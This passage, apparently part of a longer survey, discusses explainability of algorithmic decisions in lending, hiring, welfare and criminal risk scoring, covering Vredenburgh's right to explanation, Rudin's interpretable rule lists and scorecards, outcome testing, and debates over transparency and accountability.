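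### Explanation as a right

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that institutions owe people explanations because people need them to look after their own interests. In one of her examples, Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT in 2009 to rate teachers and used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could not find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs.

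Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanation because they have an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which means being able to have a say in an institution's rules, plan their lives around them, and get mistakes corrected. These abilities matter most when an institution has power over people who cannot realistically avoid it. In her view, this interest is important and under threat, other kinds of information protect it less well, and the burden of providing explanations is tolerable.

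She asks the institution to state the rule it applies and the main reasons for it, so that people can dispute either, but not to describe the model's inner workings. The institution should also tell people what generally leads to the result that the rule rewards. A lender, for example, would explain what makes people better at repaying loans, which an applicant might not learn from a counterfactual about the lender's model.

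Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to explain why she thinks evidence of unfairness is not enough. Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer rejected him, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest rating, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to the federal agency responsible. Vredenburgh argues that most applicants with the same information would not have known what to make of it, and that they would also have needed the employers' reasons for thinking the test was relevant to the job.

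Complexity makes a right to explanation hard to satisfy. A simple explanation of a complex model may be inaccurate, an accurate one may be unreadable, and tailoring explanations to each person is expensive. Vredenburgh proposes describing the rules in general terms and providing free experts who help people apply them to their own cases. When Indiana tried to automate its welfare applications, applicants received refusals for "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which document was missing. An expert who sees many such cases can also notice patterns that no single applicant could.

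She would allow only some opaque models. When the stakes are high and an institution imposes harms or distributes entitlements, she rules out procedures that give people no chance to understand how to comply with the rules. She accepts more abstract explanations for benefits such as a single job, where applicants mainly need to be as well informed as their competitors.

The general description is the weak point of her proposal. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) reads her as accepting simplified explanations that are somewhat inaccurate, provided they suit the stakes. Such explanations work if the model roughly follows a simple rule. But in the two-input lending model that refused Daniel, "a higher income improves your chances" is true in general but doesn't help someone who also has low savings.

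In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject the right itself. They argue that in most cases an explanation is superfluous, impossible to get, or not the best way to secure what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare to support a right. However, rarity alone is not enough to reject the right, because people cannot know in advance whether their case is one of them.

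Cordasco et al. argue that some decision-makers have to discover their criteria as they decide. An employer filling a new kind of job, for example, may not know what to look for until it has met the candidates. If it has to give full reasons that others can check, it may choose criteria that are easy to state and hire a worse candidate. Cordasco et al. conclude that self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may still require one. Their objection has little force for decisions about welfare benefits, where the law sets the criteria in advance.

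Some arguments for explanation do not depend on what people can do with an explanation. According to *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), those who use AI to exercise power over others must do so legitimately and with proper authority, and good results are not enough. Grant, Behrends and Basl argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* (2023) that decision-makers owe people proper consideration and sometimes fail to give it when they rely on a system they cannot understand. On this view, the bank could wrong Ruth by relying on such a system, even if she never asked for reasons.

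### Replacing opaque models with readable ones

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that institutions should use interpretable models for such decisions from the start, rather than try to explain opaque ones. A post-hoc explanation cannot match the model perfectly, she reasons, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and the reader can't tell which cases those are.

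She gives the example of ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, the risk score in the Loomis case. ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race, and inferred that COMPAS scores depended on race even among people of the same age and criminal history. But COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can produce similar scores to one that does not.

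This argument works best against explanations that only approximate a model. A counterfactual can be exactly true, as Daniel's was. Rudin replies that counterfactuals don't help people combine a score with facts the model leaves out. For example, COMPAS does not use the seriousness of the current offence, and a judge who does not know this cannot adjust for it properly.

### A rule list and a scorecard

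Rudin's alternative to COMPAS is a list of three rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

For everyone else, the prediction is no arrest. A program called CORELS found these rules by searching past records for the list that minimises

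share of cases classified wrongly + λ × number of rules

The program adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error rate by at least λ. If λ is 0.01, the rule must lower it by at least one percentage point.

The rule list and COMPAS produced false positives and false negatives at similar rates on data from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If staff mistype each factor 1 percent of the time, the chance of at least one mistake on a form with 130 factors is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 percent.

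The comparison shows that the secrecy of COMPAS brought defendants no gain in accuracy. It is weaker evidence about complex models, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin believes that people could read it if its owner published it. Better evidence comes from a 2018 competition in which the scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an interpretable model, which won a prize. She reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the black boxes.

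The three rules predict an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record, but not for a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences. The rules are as accurate as COMPAS, but that does not make this fair. Because anyone can read the rules, though, a defendant's lawyer could quickly point out the problem to a judge, which nobody could do with a secret questionnaire.

A scorecard gives a probability instead of a yes or no. The one below, also from Rudin's article, estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison.

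| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two prior arrests | +1 |
| Prior arrests also above a second, higher threshold | +1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

These percentages follow the formula

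risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − total))

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, gets 2 points and a risk of 73.1 percent. With the same record, a 30-year-old has a risk of 50 percent and a 45-year-old 26.9 percent. A prisoner can check his total by hand, and a parole board can see that the card ignores everything he has done in prison.

### Why a simple model may exist

Rudin also offers a general reason to expect that simple models can be accurate. For any set of records, many different models usually perform almost as well as the best one. Researchers call them the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In symbols, it contains every model f for which

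error(f) ≤ error of the best model + ε

where ε is the loss of accuracy that the user will tolerate. If the best model is wrong 18.5 percent of the time and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong no more than 19.5 percent of the time. When this set is large and varied, Rudin argues, it probably contains a simple model.

This argument gives reason for optimism but doesn't prove that a simple, accurate model exists. Even if one does, finding it can be computationally very hard, and someone who knows the field has to decide what counts as readable. Rudin acknowledges that many organisations have no analysts trained to build one. Equally accurate models also disagree about individuals, as the 100 forests did about Ruth, so a bank that switched to a scorecard might make no more mistakes than before but refuse different people.

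People can sometimes make a readable model more accurate because they can see what is wrong with it. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 percent. Reading the models helped her team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and fixing these brought much larger gains. Applicants might find errors in a bank's data in the same way. Suppose a forest misjudges 1,850 of 10,000 applicants and a scorecard misjudges 1,950. If the scorecard helps 150 of the applicants it misjudged to correct errors in their files and get the right decision, 1,800 wrong decisions remain, 50 fewer than with the forest.

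Rudin suggests two rules for governments. Under the stricter one, nobody could use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. Under the weaker one, organisations that introduce a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable models are for the same task. The weaker rule would be easier to enforce and would make organisations try interpretable models. It would also show the public how much more accurate the black box is, if the organisations made an honest attempt to build a good interpretable model.

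### How much accuracy readable models give up

For data in tables, such as credit files, replacing an opaque model with a simple one often loses little accuracy. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. But a simple model can miss some patterns even when its average accuracy is similar.

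*Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of assigning unemployed people in Switzerland to training programmes. It uses records from 2003 to estimate how many of the next 31 months people would spend in work under each method.

| Method | Estimated months in work |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual choices | 14.53 |
| Opaque model | 18.17 |
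| Readable decision tree, without sex or nationality | 17.88 |
| A computer course for everyone | 17.87 |

The tree comes within 0.29 months, or about nine days, of the opaque model and appears to do much better than the caseworkers, but giving everybody a computer course does almost exactly as well as the tree. Compared with giving everybody that course, choosing courses individually adds about nine days of work per person with the opaque model and less than half a day with the tree. The tree is easy to read partly because it contains very little information about who benefits from which course, so its performance supports Rudin less strongly than it first appears to.

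The tree also had less information because it could use only age, previous earnings and whether a person had a degree. A larger tree with more facts might have done better but been harder to read. An employment office might still prefer the tree, or the single course, because nine days in 31 months is a small gain. The example shows that an institution should compare its readable model with the simplest policy as well as with a black box.

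Interpretable models are harder to build for images, because a rule about single pixels would mean nothing to anyone. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in this field. Her team built a neural network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training images. It might identify a sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training images, and this comparison is the actual basis of its answer. The first such networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones from which the team derived them. A viewer can see which parts the network matched, which would help a radiologist more than a patient, but not how it calculated that they were similar.

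A scorecard can't read a résumé or a doctor's notes as a language model can. An employer could use a language model to extract a few facts, such as years of experience, and then apply a published scorecard to them. An applicant could check both the facts and the points. But the language model might miss some of her experience or describe the same career differently for men and women, so the employer would have to test the extraction separately.

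### Readable by whom?

Ruth may not be able to understand a model that Rudin's colleagues can. The model that won the FICO prize was additive, so an analyst can examine the effect of each input separately, but Ruth would have to interpret a curve for every input. She would find the scorecard easier, but she could not tell from the points why a fact matters.

In the apartment and loan experiments described earlier, seeing the formula or the rule made participants worse at catching mistakes, so these experiments also give little reason to expect that people will use a readable model well. But the participants had to judge unfamiliar cases quickly and alone, while someone refused in a real case has more time and might get help.

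For the public, the main advantage of a readable model is that an adviser, a journalist or a lawyer could recalculate the score, see exactly what would change it, and explain this to the person affected. Vredenburgh's free experts could do their work far better with a scorecard than with a rough description of a forest. Rudin adds that the reason for each person's result can be short even when the model is large. For example, an applicant might need only the one rule that led to her refusal, even if the full list had fifty.

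### Testing instead of explaining

A third group thinks institutions should worry less about explanations and more about results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and Alex John London argued in 2019 that they should treat opaque AI the same way. Buijsman quotes him as saying that favouring explainability over accuracy is "unwarranted in domains where our knowledge of underlying causal systems is lacking". Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues made a similar comparison with paracetamol in 2021. They argued that current explanation methods cannot show whether a decision about a particular patient is right, and recommended thorough testing in different settings instead.

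The argument for using an opaque model is strong when it clearly performs better than a readable one. Suppose 1,000 people have a tumour, and an opaque model misses 20 of them while a readable one misses 50. A hospital that chooses the readable model leaves 30 more people without a diagnosis, and few of them would accept a good explanation in its place.

But a drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, while most tests of a model only compare its answers with past records. Buijsman argues that accuracy on such tests is a poor guide to results when a person makes the final decision. In one experiment he describes, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5 percent of the time on their own and 53.9 percent with advice from a system that was 86 percent accurate, mostly because they ignored the advice when they disagreed with it. In another,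 181 recruiters assessed job candidates with AI help. Those with an 85 percent accurate system did worse than those with a 75 percent accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

Buijsman concludes that people need explanations to know when to follow the system. The experiments described earlier suggest that the evidence for this is weak, although he cites a few studies that found benefits from explanations designed to make the system's answers easier to check. He also accepts that if people still get better results with an opaque system, nobody can object to it on the basis of outcomes. Supporters of testing can therefore answer most of his criticism by testing the doctor and the model together, in trials like those used for drugs.

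Some supporters of testing also want to know what information a model uses. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma define reliability broadly enough to include expert knowledge about whether the inputs make sense. A system that predicted criminality from photographs of faces would fail their standard even if it did well on an accuracy test. In an example from Rudin, a neural network for chest X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, a word that described the machine, not the patient. More tests at the same hospital might have missed this because the shortcut worked there, but a test at a hospital that used its machines differently could have revealed it.

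Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that institutions can solve several of the problems explanations are meant to address without explaining the model. They can find discrimination by comparing results across groups. Decision-makers mainly need to know which facts the model considered in order to combine its score with their own judgement. Buijsman doubts the second point because showing people how much each input mattered has not improved their decisions. But a list of inputs is simpler than SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a result. A judge who knew that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current offence would have most of the information Rudin wants judges to have when they combine its score with their own judgement.

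The comparison with drugs is weaker outside medicine. A patient and her doctor usually want the same thing, and she can refuse the treatment. Ruth can't refuse to be scored if she wants the loan, and her bank may prefer wrongly refusing ten good applicants to lending to one bad one. Tests could measure how often the bank refuses good applicants, but they wouldn't show whether it was wrong about her or whether it should be allowed to use her shopping records.

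Tests may also miss rare situations. *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, an essay by the law professor Katherine Strandburg, points out that opacity makes it harder to judge whether a tool's criteria will work in unusual cases. If a rule counts every absence from the country against a claimant, an official who reads it can foresee a problem for someone who goes abroad for an operation. Testing would not reveal that problem if none of the test cases involved such a person.

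In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) propose combining testing with disclosure. They argue that lenders, employers and agencies act partly on the public's behalf and may use secrecy to hide choices that serve only themselves. Publishing error rates reveals no trade secrets and does not help applicants game the system. If the rates differ sharply between groups, or if one type of error is much more common than the other, the organisation would have to justify the pattern or disclose more.

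Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 20 percent of good applicants and wrongly approves 2 percent of bad ones. It may have a good reason, such as the size of the losses from default. Or it may be using a crude model because the harm from its mistakes falls on refused applicants. A regulator could not tell which from the two figures, but would have grounds to ask the lender.

### Are machines held to a stricter standard?

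These demands may seem unfair when people who make the same decisions can't fully explain themselves either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are.

Psychologists have good evidence that people misunderstand their own choices. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to explain their choice. Most did not notice and sincerely gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. People also overrate their understanding of how other people decide. Emma Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports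 that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues attribute the special demand for algorithmic transparency to this mistake.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the argument in two premises in order to reject it:

1. Opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.

The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true. If loan officers and models are equally opaque, perhaps both should improve. American credit law already requires lenders to give specific reasons, whether a loan officer or a model decides.

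Peters challenges the first premise. When people give a reason, they often commit themselves to acting on it. A loan officer who tells Ruth that he refused her because she had been in her job for less than two years may be wrong about his own motives. But he now has a reason to treat the next applicant with a new job the same way, and his colleagues can remind him if he doesn't. A program that explains a model's output has no such effect on the model. In the moral dilemma described earlier, GPT-5.2 likewise cited a principle in one case and broke it in the next.

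Peters claims that human decisions are only sometimes more transparent for this reason. An organisation could also commit to standing by its model's explanations. If the bank promised to approve anyone who met the conditions on an explanation card, the explanation would bind the bank much as the loan officer's reason binds him, and more reliably if a court could enforce the promise.

Zerilli has proposed that explanations of automated decisions should help people predict future decisions at least as well as human explanations do. Researchers have measured how much language models' explanations improve predictions, but comparing them with human explanations would require testing loan officers' or recruiters' explanations in the same way.

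Even if humans and machines did equally well on such a test, there could be reasons to treat them differently. A careless loan officer affects the applicants he handles, while a faulty model can make the same mistake about everyone who applies. Vredenburgh adds that explanations are easier to produce for algorithms than for people. She thinks the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, and Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations. Zerilli and colleagues still have a point that critics of an opaque model should compare it with the officials who would otherwise decide, not with an ideal judge.

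### Seeing inside without having power

Other critics think the debate pays too much attention to what people know. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that seeing a system is different from understanding it. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) summarises their objections, including that systems change while people are examining them. Transparency has therefore often failed to bring the accountability its supporters expected.

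In *Slave to the Algorithm* (2017), Edwards and Veale doubted that a right to explanation was the remedy people needed, while others were still debating whether European law contained one. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they described a "transparency fallacy", in which such a right looks like a remedy but gives people little real help. Privacy law has long relied on individuals to read notices, make requests and complain, which is more than most people can manage. Edwards and Veale would keep individual rights but pay more attention to impact assessments, judicial review and agencies that act on users' behalf.

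Robodebt supports them, since the government kept averaging incomes even as people won their cases at tribunals. Vredenburgh, however, cites the scheme as a success for explanation, because campaigners publicised the general method and people could then correct mistaken debts. Both accounts are true, because correcting individual debts did not stop the scheme.

Information can give people power when they can act on it together. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, kept its workers from sharing information about the people who hired them. Researchers built Turkopticon, which let workers report bad employers to one another. According to Murray-Rust and colleagues, this helped them act collectively to get better work. Workers needed to know how particular employers behaved, not how Amazon's software worked, and they could respond by turning down the next job.

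Vredenburgh accepts much of this criticism. She writes that people can't use an explanation to overturn a refusal of benefits if there is no appeals process, and that an appeals process is useless to people who don't know whether they should appeal. She puts more weight on people's need to know whether to appeal than Edwards and Veale do, as they emphasize the need for an appeals process. A government with a limited budget might still have to choose between paying for better explanations and a stronger regulator.

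### Where the positions conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears once the decision is specified. If a scorecard predicts loan defaults as well as a random forest does, supporters of testing have no reason to prefer the forest. London argues for keeping the more accurate model, and here neither is more accurate. Vredenburgh should prefer the scorecard too, since its rules need no simplification. The bank may still have a commercial objection, because such a simple model is hard to sell or protect.

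Rudin's and London's positions conflict over medical scans if the opaque model finds more tumours than a readable one. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had never encountered a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box, so she would expect further work to produce a readable model that performs as well. But some patients need a diagnosis before that work is done. A hospital could reasonably use the opaque model, test it together with its doctors, and replace it when a readable model performs as well.

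Vredenburgh and Rudin also disagree about approximate explanations. Vredenburgh would let an institution use a complex model and describe it with simpler rules. Rudin considers such descriptions misleading and would stop calling them explanations. The evidence on post-hoc methods favours Rudin's view when a person will rely on the description for a major decision, such as whether to save for two years. A rough description may be enough for someone who only wants to know what kinds of facts a lender considers.

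Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, proposes judging systems by their outcomes because the explanations people want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from the systems. This is a good approach for a regulator deciding whether to allow a system, but Ruth would still not know why she was refused.

Buijsman suggests avoiding the conflict by changing what the model is used for. Institutions should be wary of opaque systems whose output is practically the decision itself, such as a recommendation to refuse a loan. They could instead use opaque systems in supporting roles that let a person explain the final decision without referring to the model. For example, a bank might use an opaque model to find payslips that don't match an applicant's tax records. A loan officer would look at the documents, make the decision, and could give Ruth reasons she can check. The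 officer still sees only the discrepancies the model finds, so the bank would have to test whether it misses them more often for some applicants than for others.
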